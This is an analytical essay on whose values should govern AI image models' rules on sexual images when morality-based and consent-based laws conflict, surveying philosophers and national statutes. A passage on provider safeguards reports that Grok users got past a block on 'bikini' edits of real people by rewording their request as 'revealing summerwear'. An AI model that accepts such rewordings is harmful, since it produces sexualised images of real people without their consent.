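# Whose values should govern AI rules on sexual images when laws disagree about the wrong

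## What do laws disagree about when they forbid a sexual image?

An AI image model produces a picture from a written request or alters a photograph that a user uploads. Its provider, the company that offers the model to the public or to other businesses, usually trains one model and opens it to users in nearly every country. Those countries forbid different sexual images, and for different reasons. Some laws forbid an image because its content offends public morals, and others because the person in it never agreed. The same request can therefore be lawful for one user and criminal for another, and the provider has to decide what the model will do for each of them.

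Legal advice settles only part of that decision. Where the law leaves room, the provider chooses between its users' conflicting moral views. AI researchers treat this as a problem of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with different values rather than an average of those values.

### Decency and consent as grounds for a ban

Morality-based laws, such as those against obscenity and pornography, forbid sexual material because it offends decency or public morals, whether or not the people shown agreed to it. A court applying such a law looks first at the picture's content, especially how much nudity or sexual activity it shows.

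A consent-based law forbids making or sharing an image of a person because that person did not agree. To apply it, a court needs facts from outside the image, such as who the person is and what she agreed to. These laws target non-consensual intimate images, which are real or fabricated sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's agreement. They include sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images or videos of a real person that someone fabricated or altered with AI. SWGfL's *Model National Framework*, a blueprint for governments from a British online-safety charity and its partners, covers authentic, synthetic and manipulated images. The person must be identifiable because without a likeness, meaning the face, body, voice or other features by which people recognise someone, there is nobody whose consent could be at issue.

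Consent-based laws also differ over which act they punish. Bailie (2026) compared national laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* and found that a range of jurisdictions criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes, while a smaller but growing number also criminalise creating or requesting them. This difference matters a lot for image models because they create the images.

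Most countries mix the two kinds of law, in very unequal proportions. Australia has both in one statute, the Online Safety Act, which lets people complain about intimate images of themselves that others shared without consent (Australian Government, 2021). A separate scheme in the Act restricts "illegal or offensive" content by reference to national classification standards (Australian Government, *Current legislation*). Kenya combines the two in a single offence of distributing "obscene or intimate images". According to Media Defence's *Non-Consensual Sharing of Intimate Images*, that wording criminalises the sharing of all intimate images, which could deter victims from coming forward.

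SWGfL (2026) reports from an international forum that many states have no specific offence of distributing intimate images without consent and rely instead on obscenity, defamation or privacy law. One such substitute, a ban on distributing any pornography, will cover some of the same images, but SWGfL's moderator at the forum thought it unlikely to satisfy Article 16 of the UN Cybercrime Convention, which requires an offence based on lack of consent.

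According to a rough worldwide count in *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws* (Blum-Dumontet, 2026), 110 countries had no law against image-based abuse as of January 2025, 67 had laws in line with Article 16, and 18 had laws that fell short of it. The count is becoming dated, since it puts the United States among the 18 but predates the federal Take It Down Act of 2025. It also leaves out morality-based laws, so a country among the 110 may have very strict laws on sexual images that don't consider whether the person shown agreed.

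### Four example images

Four cases bring out where the two kinds of law part company. All the people in them are adults.

1. An explicit picture of a real adult who agreed to it. A performer who licenses her likeness to a studio would be one instance, and a user who asks the model to alter his own photograph would be another.
2. A sexual deepfake of a real adult who did not agree.
3. A picture without nudity that exposes someone in her community, such as a woman who covers her hair in public, shown without her headscarf.
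4. An explicit picture of an invented adult, who looks like nobody in particular.

| Example image | Morality-based law | Consent-based law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit, real adult who agreed | Forbids | Allows |
| 2. Sexual deepfake, real adult who did not agree | Forbids | Forbids, if the law covers fabricated images |
| 3. No nudity, but exposes her in her community | Usually allows | Usually allows; Australia is an exception |
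| 4. Explicit, invented adult | Forbids | Allows |

The table shows the typical form of each kind of law, but real statutes vary. Many countries with obscenity laws tolerate explicit material among adults and punish only the worst of it, or only its public display. Others have much stricter laws than the table suggests. Lakshané (2024) notes in *Non-consensual intimate imagery* that some anti-pornography laws may treat a couple's private, consensual pictures as the production of pornography. Under such a law, image 1 is an offence even if it never leaves the phone.

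Both kinds of law forbid image 2, but they protect different things. Under a morality-based law, the deepfake would be just as criminal if the woman had posed for it, whereas under a consent-based law her refusal is what makes it a crime. This affects how the law treats her when she goes to the police. A consent-based law treats her as the victim of a crime, while a morality-based law treats her as someone who appears in obscene material.

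Image 3 is the awkward case because neither kind of law was designed for it. The best evidence that it belongs on the list comes from Pakistan. *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images* (2026), by Chayn, an organisation that supports survivors of gender-based violence, draws on interviews with 64 people in Pakistan and its diaspora between July 2025 and February 2026: 32 survivors, 18 other women and members of gender minorities, and 14 experts. The pictures they described as dangerous included ones that showed someone with uncovered hair, dancing at a party, or sitting beside a man who was neither husband nor close relative, as well as AI-generated pictures made from a photograph of someone's face. They reported consequences ranging from lost jobs and education cut short to forced marriage and violence, and some survivors feared for their lives. Interviews like these can show how such harm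 comes about, but not how common it is. In *Expanding Concepts of Non-Consensual Image-Disclosure Abuse*, Batool drew on interviews with victims, relatives and investigating officers, and on cases at a Pakistani law enforcement agency, and also found that people there count far more kinds of picture as abuse than Western definitions do.

Almost no law follows them. Article 16 of the UN convention, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, protects adults only against images that show exposed sexual parts or sexual activity, so a country can meet the treaty standard without forbidding image 3. Chayn believes that Australia is the only country whose law explicitly counts pictures of a person without religious or cultural dress as intimate images. The Australian provision covers both altered and unaltered pictures. France covers many such photographs through its privacy law,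 which generally requires the consent of anyone identifiable in a picture taken in a private place, clothed or not.

The positions reverse for image 4. A consent-based law does not forbid it, because no real person's agreement is missing, while a morality-based law forbids it because it is explicit. The case is harder if the "invented" adult resembles a real one closely enough for her colleagues to recognise her. Image 4 has then become image 2, possibly without the user intending it.

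The real disagreement is therefore over images 1 and 4, where one kind of law forbids what the other permits. A provider could comply with both by refusing every explicit image everywhere, because a law that permits a picture does not oblige anyone to produce it. But adults in permissive countries would then live under the decency rules of the strictest countries, and the women in Chayn's interviews would gain nothing, because the pictures that endangered many of them are not explicit.

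### Sexual images of children

Both kinds of law forbid sexual images of children. A morality-based law does so whether or not the person shown agreed, as it does for adults. A consent-based law does so because it holds that a child cannot give valid consent. The Australian Act excludes a child's agreement from its definition of consent. Article 16 of the UN convention does the same for any image of a person under 18 that counts as child sexual abuse material. The European Union's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images also treats adults and children separately. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that explicit consent can make an image of an adult lawful, while a separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

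Article 14 of the convention turns this common ground into a duty. States that join must criminalise producing, distributing, seeking out and possessing such material, including depictions of simulated sexual activity. A state may limit the offence to pictures of existing persons, which would exclude a child invented by a model, and it may exempt pictures that minors take of themselves. These exceptions are of little use to a provider with users in many countries, because many of the laws it faces will not include them, so the dispute over whose values should govern is about images of adults.

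The ban on images of children still limits what a provider can do for adults. An invented person has no date of birth, so a provider that permits image 4 has to judge age from appearance alone. It has to do so reliably, because if it mistakes a figure who looks like a child for an adult, it produces material that both kinds of law treat as a serious crime.

### Where a provider can act

A provider's content policy consists of its rules on what the model may produce and the training and filters that enforce them. The written rules set out the limits for users and staff, but do not stop anyone by themselves. Engineers can build some limits into the model by leaving explicit pictures out of the training data, so that it draws nudity badly or not at all, or by training it to refuse certain requests.

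Once the model is in use, a filter can check each request and any uploaded photograph before the model generates an image. Another filter can check the finished image before the user receives it. An age check can keep minors away from functions meant for adults. Geoblocking turns a feature off only for users in certain countries, and the provider usually locates them by their IP address.

These tools suit laws against explicitness better than laws based on consent, because software can measure how explicit an image is but cannot see whether the person in it agreed. A filter that examines only the output cannot distinguish image 1 from image 2, because the two may look alike, and it would let image 3 through because it looks like any other portrait. A name or an uploaded photograph in the request suggests that a real person is involved, but does not show whether she agreed. A provider that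 wants to respect consent must therefore ask for proof of it or use a rough substitute, such as refusing to sexualise any recognisable person, which blocks image 1 as well as image 2.

Since 2 December 2026, European law has made some of these choices compulsory (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026) added the ban on nudification apps to the EU's AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the ban binds a provider if the forbidden images are the system's intended purpose. It also binds a provider if the system's design, training, architecture or functions make such images reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, unless reasonable and adequate technical safeguards are in place. Kitson (2026), in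 *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that prohibits deepfakes in its terms of service but leaves the model able to make them on request has probably not done enough.

The tools also differ in whether a provider can vary them by country. Filters, age checks and geoblocks can depend on the user's location. Leaving nudity out of the training data affects every user, whatever the local law allows, unless the provider builds and maintains several models. The social network X chose geoblocking after users of its Grok model made many sexualised pictures of real people. Blum-Dumontet reports that X blocked edits that put real people into revealing clothing only in places where such edits were illegal.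 Even there, users who could no longer ask for a bikini could still get a sexualised picture by asking for "revealing summerwear".

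## What makes a sexual image wrong, according to each side?

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what can make a sexual image wrong and about when the law may forbid one. These questions are separate, because people who find an image immoral may still oppose banning it. Defenders of morality-based laws usually hold that immorality can be enough to justify a ban. Those who want to base the law on consent ask whether the image harms or wrongs someone.

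### Devlin and Hart on shared morality

The modern dispute began with a British report on the law governing homosexuality and prostitution. In 1957 the government-appointed Wolfenden Committee recommended legalising private sex between consenting men, arguing that some private morality was "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, a judge, attacked this principle in a 1959 lecture, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered him. Cuypers (2024), in *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality*, reconstructs their exchange as a debate about legal moralism, the view that the criminal law may enforce morality as such.

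Devlin argued that a society needs a shared morality as much as it needs a government, because common ideas about good and evil hold it together. In his view, a society may use the law to protect whatever it needs to exist, which is why it may punish treason. He concluded that it may also punish immorality, and that no theory can define an area of private life that the law must never enter.

Devlin imagined a jury of twelve people drawn at random to find out what a society condemns. An act is immoral for the law's purposes if all twelve would condemn it after discussion, and their judgement may rest on feeling. But he thought the law should step in only if people felt real reprobation, not just dislike. He also thought the law should respect privacy as far as possible, and that it should move slowly because tolerance changes from one generation to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia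 of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, he did not think reprobation in the Britain of his day was strong enough to put consensual gay sex beyond toleration.

Hart doubted that society would fall apart. If Devlin meant that a society is identical to its moral code, then every change in the code would end one society and begin another, which is implausible. If Devlin was predicting collapse, he needed evidence, and Hart thought the evidence plainly insufficient. Devlin's supporters could still say that existing morality is worth preserving for its own sake. Hart replied that valuing mere conformity, whatever its motives or consequences, "belongs not to morality but to taboo".

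Devlin's lecture contains a partial answer. One man who gets drunk at home every night may harm nobody else, but a country in which half the population did so would be much worse, and no principle fixes in advance how many people must do it before the law may act. This is a good point, but it is about harm on a large scale, so Hart could accept it and ask for evidence of the harm. Cuypers defends a qualified moralism on different ground. He argues that even tolerant societies want laws against sex with corpses, and that people who try to justify those laws by finding a victim have missed why the act is wrong. Lacey (2023), in *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)*, describes a recent revival of legal moralism among scholars.

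### George on why consent is not enough

Robert P. George, a Princeton professor and a critic of Devlin, defends morals laws without relying on popular feeling. According to a First Things review of his book *Making Men Moral*, he thinks a law may forbid an act only if the act really is immoral, so legislators who conclude on reflection that pornography is morally neutral must not ban it.

On the website Contemporary Thinkers, George himself argues that material which arouses desire cut off from the goods of marriage damages a community's "moral ecology", much as carcinogenic smoke from a factory damages its air. *Legal Moralism in Tension with Justice*, a critical essay on his work, lists the harms he has in mind, including weaker marriages and families and young people drawn away from virtue. George concludes that the state may restrict pornography for the common good, since everyone has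 to live in the resulting culture, but he also thinks it may tolerate some vices for prudential reasons.

On this view, a performer's consent is irrelevant, just as factory workers' consent to smoke does not help the factory's neighbours. In an essay for Public Discourse (2011), George also sees no reason to exempt pornographic art from regulation because of its artistic merit.

Flynn Evans applies this reasoning to AI in WORLD's *“Consent” is not enough*. Evans describes a Long Island man who made sexual images from photographs of women from his old high school. According to Evans, one compromising picture of a minor brought the man to justice, not the 1,198 fabricated images. Evans concludes that the law needs an honest sense of the obscene. But the case is weak evidence against consent as a test, because a law against sexual deepfakes made without consent would have covered the women too.

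George also sets out a more general liberal objection, that moral perfection may be desirable but is not a valid reason for political action, and that laws pursuing it violate people's rights. He answers that no principle of justice rules out such laws, because the common good includes people's moral integrity. He grants, according to The Dispatch, that the law cannot make people moral directly, since someone who avoids a vice only from fear of punishment gains no moral good. According to the same article, *Making Men Moral* assumes that the banned activities are corrupting and leaves the question of whether they are for later work. Readers who reject George's view of sex and marriage can therefore accept most of the book and still see no case for banning pornography.

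### Mill and Feinberg on harm and offence

Many defenders of sexual liberty start from a principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In the passage that Cuypers quotes, Mill holds that preventing harm to others is "the only purpose for which power can rightfully be exercised" over people against their will. If an adult agrees to appear in an explicit picture and other adults choose to look at it, the state has no reason under this principle to interfere unless somebody else suffers harm.

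Devlin objected that the criminal law had never followed the harm principle. A killer cannot plead that the victim asked to die, he argued, so the law must be enforcing a moral principle about the sanctity of life. Hart replied that the law sometimes protects people from themselves, as it does when it restricts drugs, and that the law against bigamy punishes a public affront to other people's feelings and not a private sin. These replies defend the harm principle by broadening it, which makes it easier to use against pornography, because a legislator can claim to be protecting users from themselves. But Hart firmly excluded the distress people feel at the bare thought of what others do in private, because counting it would leave no liberty.

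Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who wrote a four-volume work on the moral limits of the criminal law, distinguished harm from offence. In his sense, one person harms another by wrongfully setting back her interests. Offence covers passing states such as disgust, shame and embarrassment. It can also justify restrictions, but usually milder ones, and only after weighing how serious the offence is and how easily people can avoid it against the value of the conduct. An explicit picture that a user requests from an image model is easier to avoid than an explicit billboard, because it reaches someone who asked for it.

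Conway, in *Law, Liberty and Indecency* (online 2009), calls Hart's position untenable insofar as it rests on a distinction between private immorality and public indecency. One difficulty with this distinction is that offence depends on moral belief. Passers-by object to a married couple having sex in a park because they share a view of what belongs in a park, so a law against it seems to enforce that view. A defender of Feinberg can answer that the law leaves the couple free to have sex at home and protects people who cannot easily look away, without declaring the sex immoral.

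Mill and Hart were writing about coercion, which doesn't quite describe a provider declining to draw a picture. Hart thought that criminal law needs special justification because it deprives offenders of liberty and makes other people suppress their desires out of fear. A provider's refusal does neither, so a provider can act on a weaker reason than a legislature can. But if every large provider refuses, the effect on an adult who wants the picture begins to resemble a ban.

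### MacKinnon and Dworkin on subordination

Catharine MacKinnon, a legal scholar, and Andrea Dworkin, a writer, wanted the law to act against pornography but rejected the moralists' reasons. MacKinnon regarded obscenity as a moral idea and pornography as a political practice. In 1983 they drafted an ordinance for Minneapolis that defined pornography as the graphic, sexually explicit subordination of women and let women sue over it as a violation of their civil rights.

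They argued that pornography makes inequality between men and women sexually exciting, shapes how its users see and treat women, and so keeps women unequal, including women who never appeared in it. A state committed to equality should therefore give women a remedy. The performer's agreement does not answer this argument, because much of the harm falls on other women. MacKinnon also doubted that agreement given under poverty or pressure is free. Explicitness alone does not make an image wrong on this view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pornography and Censorship* notes, some explicit material shows sex between adults portrayed as equal and consenting, and their definition would not cover much of it.

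Greenberg credits MacKinnon with moving the debate from morals to specific harms, but faults her accounts of causation and consent and warns that her approach endangers broad areas of art and literature. The evidence for causation is a problem. The philosopher Claire Benn, who is sympathetic to the feminist arguments, accepts in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (2025) that researchers have found it notoriously hard to establish a causal link between pornography and harm. Some feminists answer that pornography subordinates women by what it expresses, whatever it causes, much as a "whites only" sign degrades people as soon as someone puts it up. But the sign has its owner's authority behind it, and it is unclear that pornographers have comparable authority over how people regard women.

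The argument is stronger against sexual deepfakes, where the attack on women is often open. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, describes a fabricated video circulated in 2018 to punish the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. Few viewers believed it was real, yet it set off a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats against her. If the harm lay in deception, labelling the video "fake" would have removed much of it. Mahr also discusses DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes. Its developers had trained it only on images of women, so it could not realistically undress a man. Mahr argues that consent-based laws address only part of this problem because they deal with one victim at a time and not with the platforms and habits that make women targets.

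### The deepfake that nobody shares

Ayyub's case involved publicity and threats, and every position so far can find something wrong with it. A sexual deepfake that its maker never shows to anyone is much harder. The philosopher Carl Öhman used this case to construct what he called the "pervert's dilemma", which John Danaher explains and criticises in *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Öhman imagines a man who makes a pornographic video with the face of someone he knows. The technology guarantees that she can never find out and that he can never pass the video on. Three claims then seem plausible:

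1. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without her consent is wrong.
2. Having an ordinary private sexual fantasy about someone without her consent is not wrong.
3. Under these conditions, there is no morally relevant difference between the video and the fantasy.

They cannot all be true. Anyone who keeps the first two has to find a difference that survives the secrecy.

Öhman locates the wrong of deepfake pornography in its social setting. He thinks a secret deepfake is no worse than a sexual fantasy if we consider only the two individuals involved. But he argues that the wider practice consists largely of men making images of women, and that it helps to reduce women to sexual objects even if no single video does. Most people fantasise, and fantasising isn't part of a system of that kind. Öhman accepts that, on this view, a secret deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than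 one of George W. Bush, although neither would have agreed to it.

Danaher thinks this solution largely repeats the feminist critique of all pornography and inherits its problems. Defenders of that critique have to explain away pornography that seems harmless to everyone involved, and they treat the social meaning of pornography as fixed when it can change. The critique might also imply that a man who draws his fantasies with a pencil does something wrong. Öhman resists that conclusion because such drawings play no common role in oppressing women. Danaher also objects that no real video is like the one Öhman describes, since any real file can leak. This objection matters even more for online image models. DT Next's *Moral Harm* notes, in discussing Australian law, that users of many AI tools upload data to a platform and receive the image back from it, so the picture passes through another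 company's systems before its maker sees it.

Privacy does not distinguish the video from the fantasy well. Koplin and Bhatia, a bioethicist and a law professor, argue that an AI tool cannot reveal anything truly private about someone's sexual life, because it has no information about what her body looks like and the body it shows is invented. They still condemn sexual deepfakes, both as acts of disrespect and because many people find it devastating that others view deepfakes of them. Devastation cannot settle Öhman's case, because the woman never learns of the video. Disrespect might, but that requires explaining why the video is disrespectful and the fantasy isn't.

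Not everyone accepts that these images are seriously wrong. An article from FIPA, a Canadian privacy association, defends the social value of sexual fantasy, including making and sharing some deepfakes, and opposes new criminal laws. It would have people who find such images deeply upsetting rely on civil remedies.

### Benn's argument that the image is of her

On Öhman's account, the woman in the video has a complaint only as one woman among many. Benn wants to explain why that woman has a complaint of her own, even if nobody ever sees the video.

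Benn begins by judging an act separately from a picture of it. A witness may testify in an English court, but nobody may photograph her doing so. Photographing a war crime can be right even though the crime is wrong. So filming sex is not permissible just because the sex is. If a landlord secretly films two guests having sex, the recording wrongs them because they did not consent to it, even though the sex itself is fine. Making a sexual image of someone therefore requires her consent to the image, in addition to any consent to sex.

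This covers real recordings. To extend it to fabricated ones, Benn has to show that a fabricated picture can also be "of" a person, and she describes two connections that could make it so. One is identifiability, which means that people can recognise the person in the picture. The other is a material connection, which a photograph has because it records light from the person's body. A blurred photograph of a woman from the neck down is still a photograph of her, even if she could not pick herself out. But an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in sand has not made a picture of him, because nothing connects the lines to him.

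A deepfake is made from photographs of a real person, and Benn argues that altering them does not break the connection to that person. Photographers have always altered their work. Victorian studios slimmed waists and removed freckles, and a phone can now apply a filter before it takes the picture, so there is no unaltered original. If a filter does not remove the need for consent to a nude photograph, it is hard to see why heavier editing should. The connection does become too weak at some point, for instance if a single pixel of someone's photograph sets the skin colour of a figure in a sex scene, but Benn leaves open where that point lies.

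The last step concerns the original photograph, which may be an innocent portrait that its subject published herself. Benn borrows the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, under which material is pornography if it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. By this definition, a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe can be pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*. A new setting can thus turn an innocent picture into pornography, and so can grafting a face onto a sex scene. Benn concludes that making pornography of a person without her consent wrongs her, even if she suffers no harm.

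Benn considers the objection that people have already consented by accepting a website's terms and conditions. She replies that hardly anyone gives informed or free consent that way, and that consent to sexual images has stricter requirements than other consent. A patient's chosen proxy may approve surgery for her but not pornography of her, and a general licence to use her photographs does not cover pornography either.

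Benn's argument is most open to doubt in answering Öhman's dilemma. A fantasy also resembles a particular woman and has a causal history that leads back to her through memory. Benn's analogy with the landlord is also imperfect, because the landlord spies on something real. Her case therefore depends on the claim that producing an image of someone is a different kind of act from imagining her. That claim is plausible, and most laws assume it, but a committed sceptic could say it is the point in dispute.

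### The positions applied to the four example images

| Basis for a rule | Image 1: explicit, real adult who agreed | Image 2: sexual deepfake without agreement | Image 3: no nudity, but exposes her | Image 4: explicit, invented adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared morality (Devlin) | Depends on the society | Depends on the society | Depends on the society | Depends on the society |
| Moral ecology (George) | Forbid | Forbid | Outside the argument about pornography | Forbid |
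| Harm (Mill) | Allow | Forbid if it harms her or is likely to | Forbid where it harms her or is likely to | Allow |
| Harm and offence (Feinberg) | Restrict unwanted display | Forbid if it harms her or is likely to | Forbid where it harms her or is likely to | Restrict unwanted display |
| Subordination (MacKinnon and Dworkin) | Oppose if it subordinates women | Oppose | Outside their definition | Oppose if it subordinates women |
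| Consent to one's image (Benn) | Allow | Forbid, even if nobody else sees it | Possibly forbid | Allow |

Devlin's test gives a provider little guidance because it assumes a single society. Twelve jurors drawn from all the users of a worldwide image model would be unlikely to agree about image 1 or image 4. Jurors from one town might all condemn image 3, but they could be condemning the woman's uncovered hair. A law built on their feelings might then punish her as well as the man who made the picture.

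A follower of Mill would find it hard to justify banning image 2 if it stays on its maker's computer. The ban would have to rest on the risk that the file gets out, which is real, but the woman's protection would then depend on how well the maker guards his files. Benn gives a direct reason to forbid the image. The harm principle works better for image 3, because it covers any picture that endangers someone, while Benn's argument is mainly about pornography. She does allow that other uses of a person's image may require consent, such as putting someone's face in an advertisement or on a news story about obesity.

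Benn's argument, like a consent-based law, permits image 4. AI complicates this in two ways. A model may have learned from photographs of many real people, which gives each of them some causal connection to every face it draws, though presumably one as weak as the single pixel's. And if an invented face happens to match a real woman's, the ant example suggests that the picture might not be of her. The harm principle depends only on whether the picture hurts her, so in such a case it protects her better than Benn's argument does.

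Benn adds that consent may be necessary but not sufficient. Someone can accept her whole argument about image 2 and still agree with George or MacKinnon that image 1 is wrong.

### Different principles and different social facts

The disagreement over Image 3 differs from the others because it can arise between people who accept the same principle, that nobody should expose a person to serious harm by showing her in a way she has not agreed to. Suppose one person lives where a woman can lose her education or her safety because of a photograph of her unveiled, as some of the people Chayn interviewed did. Another lives where the same photograph would be an ordinary holiday picture. They will judge the photograph differently, and both can be right under that principle, just as a doctor can be right to prescribe penicillin to one patient and refuse it to another who is allergic.

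Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to some society's standards, and they often cite how widely moral judgements vary. The variation over image 3 doesn't support relativism if it comes from applying a single principle to different social facts. A relativist can still answer that the principle itself binds only the societies that accept it, so the example does not refute relativism.

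Disagreement about principle doesn't prove relativism either. Mill and George both claim to have found the right standard for any society, and one or both of them may be mistaken. Hart distinguishes positive morality, which is what a society accepts, from critical morality, which is the set of principles people use to judge what it accepts. Some societies have condemned and punished relationships between black and white people, which shows what their positive morality was but not whether the punishment was justified. Even Devlin relied on a principle of critical morality, that every society is entitled to defend its own code.

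So a universal rule need not forbid the same pictures everywhere. A ban on exposed breasts forbids the same pictures in both towns, but it doesn't protect the woman in image 3. A ban on exposing people to serious harm without their agreement would protect her where she needs it and still allow the holiday picture. However, whoever applies that rule must know what a picture means where the person shown lives, and nobody can tell that from the picture alone.

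Such a rule can take account of the neighbours' beliefs without endorsing them. It protects the woman because her neighbours may hurt her, even if they have no right to. Since the rule depends on her agreement, she can still publish a photograph of herself with her hair uncovered.

Image 4 is harder to sort, because the dispute over it is partly factual. George expects pornography to weaken marriages, and a follower of Mill who came to agree might see a case for limits. If research showed that it doesn't, George would lose part of his argument. But he would still hold that arousing desire apart from the goods of marriage is bad in itself, and Mill's followers would still deny that this could justify a ban, whatever they learned about the society.

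## How do morality-based laws define the offence?

Under a morality-based law, a prosecutor has to prove that the material is of a forbidden kind, that it falls below some standard of decency, and that the defendant did something with it that the law punishes. Whether the person shown consented is usually not an element of the offence. Many of these laws, including India's, descend from an English judgment of 1868.

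### The Hicklin test

Henry Scott of Wolverhampton sold a pamphlet called *The Confessional Unmasked*, which quoted the sexual questions that Catholic priests supposedly asked women in confession. Scott wanted to discredit the Church, not to titillate, but the judges in *Regina v Hicklin* held that magistrates could destroy the pamphlets. Lord Chief Justice Cockburn's test was whether the material tended "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and who might get hold of it.

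This standard is very strict because a work's effect on the most impressionable person who might come across it determines whether anyone may have it. Scott's motive didn't help him, and later courts let prosecutors rely on a few isolated passages. In 1959, England replaced the test with a statute that requires courts to consider the whole work and its likely audience, and to acquit if publication serves the public good, for instance as literature.

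### The Miller test and local standards

American courts had already abandoned Hicklin by then. Their current test comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), in which Marvin Miller had posted brochures for pornographic books to people who had not asked for them. A jury may find a work obscene, and so outside the protection of the First Amendment, only if all three parts of the test are met:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
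2. The work shows sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, and shows it in a patently offensive way.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The "community" is local, because the Supreme Court saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate. This is close to Devlin's jury, except that local feeling cannot override certain limits. In 1974 the Court reversed a Georgia jury's conviction of a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film, because the film was not patently offensive. In 1987 it added that jurors must judge a work's value as a reasonable person would, regardless of local opinion.

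Local standards are a problem for online publishers, whose material can be judged by the standards of the place where someone downloads it. In the 1990s, a couple in California ran a members-only computer bulletin board with explicit pictures. A postal inspector in Tennessee joined and downloaded some. A Memphis jury convicted the couple by local standards, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 1996. An image model's provider could face the same problem within a single country.

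### Indonesia's Pornography Law

Indonesia's parliament passed the Pornography Law in October 2008. *Porn Laws in English* (2008), a translation of the bill published by Indonesia Matters, lists sketches, illustrations, animation and cartoons as well as photographs, and the enacted law kept them all. Article 4 forbids making or distributing pornography that explicitly shows, for example, intercourse, masturbation, nudity or genitals. The ban applies only if the material also violates society's norms of decency.

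Those norms are hard to define in a country as varied as Indonesia. Inside Indonesia reports that earlier drafts raised doubts about whether performances common in Bali and Java would remain legal. The final text includes a promise to respect regional culture, and its elucidation, the official commentary that parliament enacts with a statute, makes context relevant to whether an image is pornographic. For example, a photograph of a model in a bikini need not be.

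Researchers at the monitoring centre of Indonesia's parliament (DPR RI) reviewed the 2008 pornography law after fifteen years, consulting police, academics and support groups in three provinces. Their slides, *Kajian Evaluasi dan Pemantauan Pelaksanaan Undang-Undang Nomor 44 Tahun 2008 tentang Pornografi*, report that officials still interpreted the law's definition of pornography in conflicting ways. Some acts that few people would call pornography could satisfy the definition's literal wording.

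### Article 27(1) and the ruling of April 2025

A second Indonesian statute, the Electronic Information and Transactions Law, was vaguer still. Its Article 27(1) banned distributing electronic content "violating decency" and for years did not define the phrase. According to DPR RI, police and prosecutors often preferred it to the Pornography Law, even though the latter had heavier penalties. A 2024 amendment defined the phrase in its elucidation as displaying nudity, genitals or sexual activity contrary to the values that prevail in society at that place and time.

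Jovi Andrea Bachtiar, a prosecutor, then asked the Constitutional Court to review the phrase. He argued that it was too broad and that officials could use it against their critics. On 29 April 2025 the court declared this part of the petition inadmissible, so it neither upheld the phrase nor struck it down. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 115/PUU-XXII/2024* (2025), the judges did so because they found the petition contradictory. Its body asked them to declare the phrase constitutional if read in a certain way, while its formal request asked them to declare it unconstitutional unless read in that way. They also remarked that the elucidation already contained the reading Bachtiar wanted. The same judgment narrowed a separate offence of spreading false news, so it is easy to mistake for a ruling on decency too.

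### Article 407 of the new Criminal Code

The ruling matters less now because Article 27(1) is no longer in force. Indonesia's new Criminal Code took effect on 2 January 2026. A statute signed the same day, the Republic of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2026 tentang Penyesuaian Pidana* (2026), amended the code. The amended code replaces Article 27(1) and the penalty clause for Article 4 of the Pornography Law with Article 407.

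Article 407 punishes anyone who produces, makes, copies, distributes, broadcasts, imports, exports, offers, trades, rents out or provides pornography. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison or a "category VI" fine of 2 billion rupiah, a little over US$100,000. Literasi Hukum's *Legal Guarantees for Victim Protection Revenge Porn in Indonesia* quotes the 2023 wording, which also set a minimum of six months in prison, but the amendment removed that minimum. The maximum fine for a company is 5 billion rupiah, which is small for a large provider, but a court may also suspend the company's business for up to two years.

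The article exempts works of art, culture, sport, health and science. Under its elucidation, courts should interpret "pornography" by the standards of society at a particular time and place. The text adds the English phrase "contemporary community standard", the language of *Miller*. The elucidation also excludes making pornography for oneself, which may protect a user who asks an image model for an explicit picture and keeps it. The exclusion is much less likely to protect the provider, which makes the picture for someone else and provides it to them.

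### India and Japan

Section 67 of India's Information Technology Act punishes anyone who publishes or transmits obscene material electronically, with up to three years in prison and a fine for a first offence. Material is obscene if it is lascivious, appeals to the prurient interest, or tends to deprave and corrupt the people likely to see it. The last test comes from Hicklin, but it applies to the likely audience rather than to anyone who might come across the material. In 2014 the Supreme Court of India rejected Hicklin in favour of community standards, in a case about a magazine photograph of the tennis player Boris Becker posing nude with his fiancée. Nudity alone therefore does not make an image obscene. Section 67A sets heavier penalties for material showing sexually explicit acts.

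Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to distribute obscene material or display it in public, punishable by up to two years in prison. It also covers possessing such material in order to sell copies, but not private possession. Japanese courts treat material as obscene if it needlessly arouses sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and runs against good sexual morals. In 1957, the Supreme Court upheld convictions over a translation of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and said that judges must guard society against moral decay even if much of the public has become too numb to recognise obscenity. So the Japanese standard, unlike a community standard, was not meant simply to reflect public opinion.

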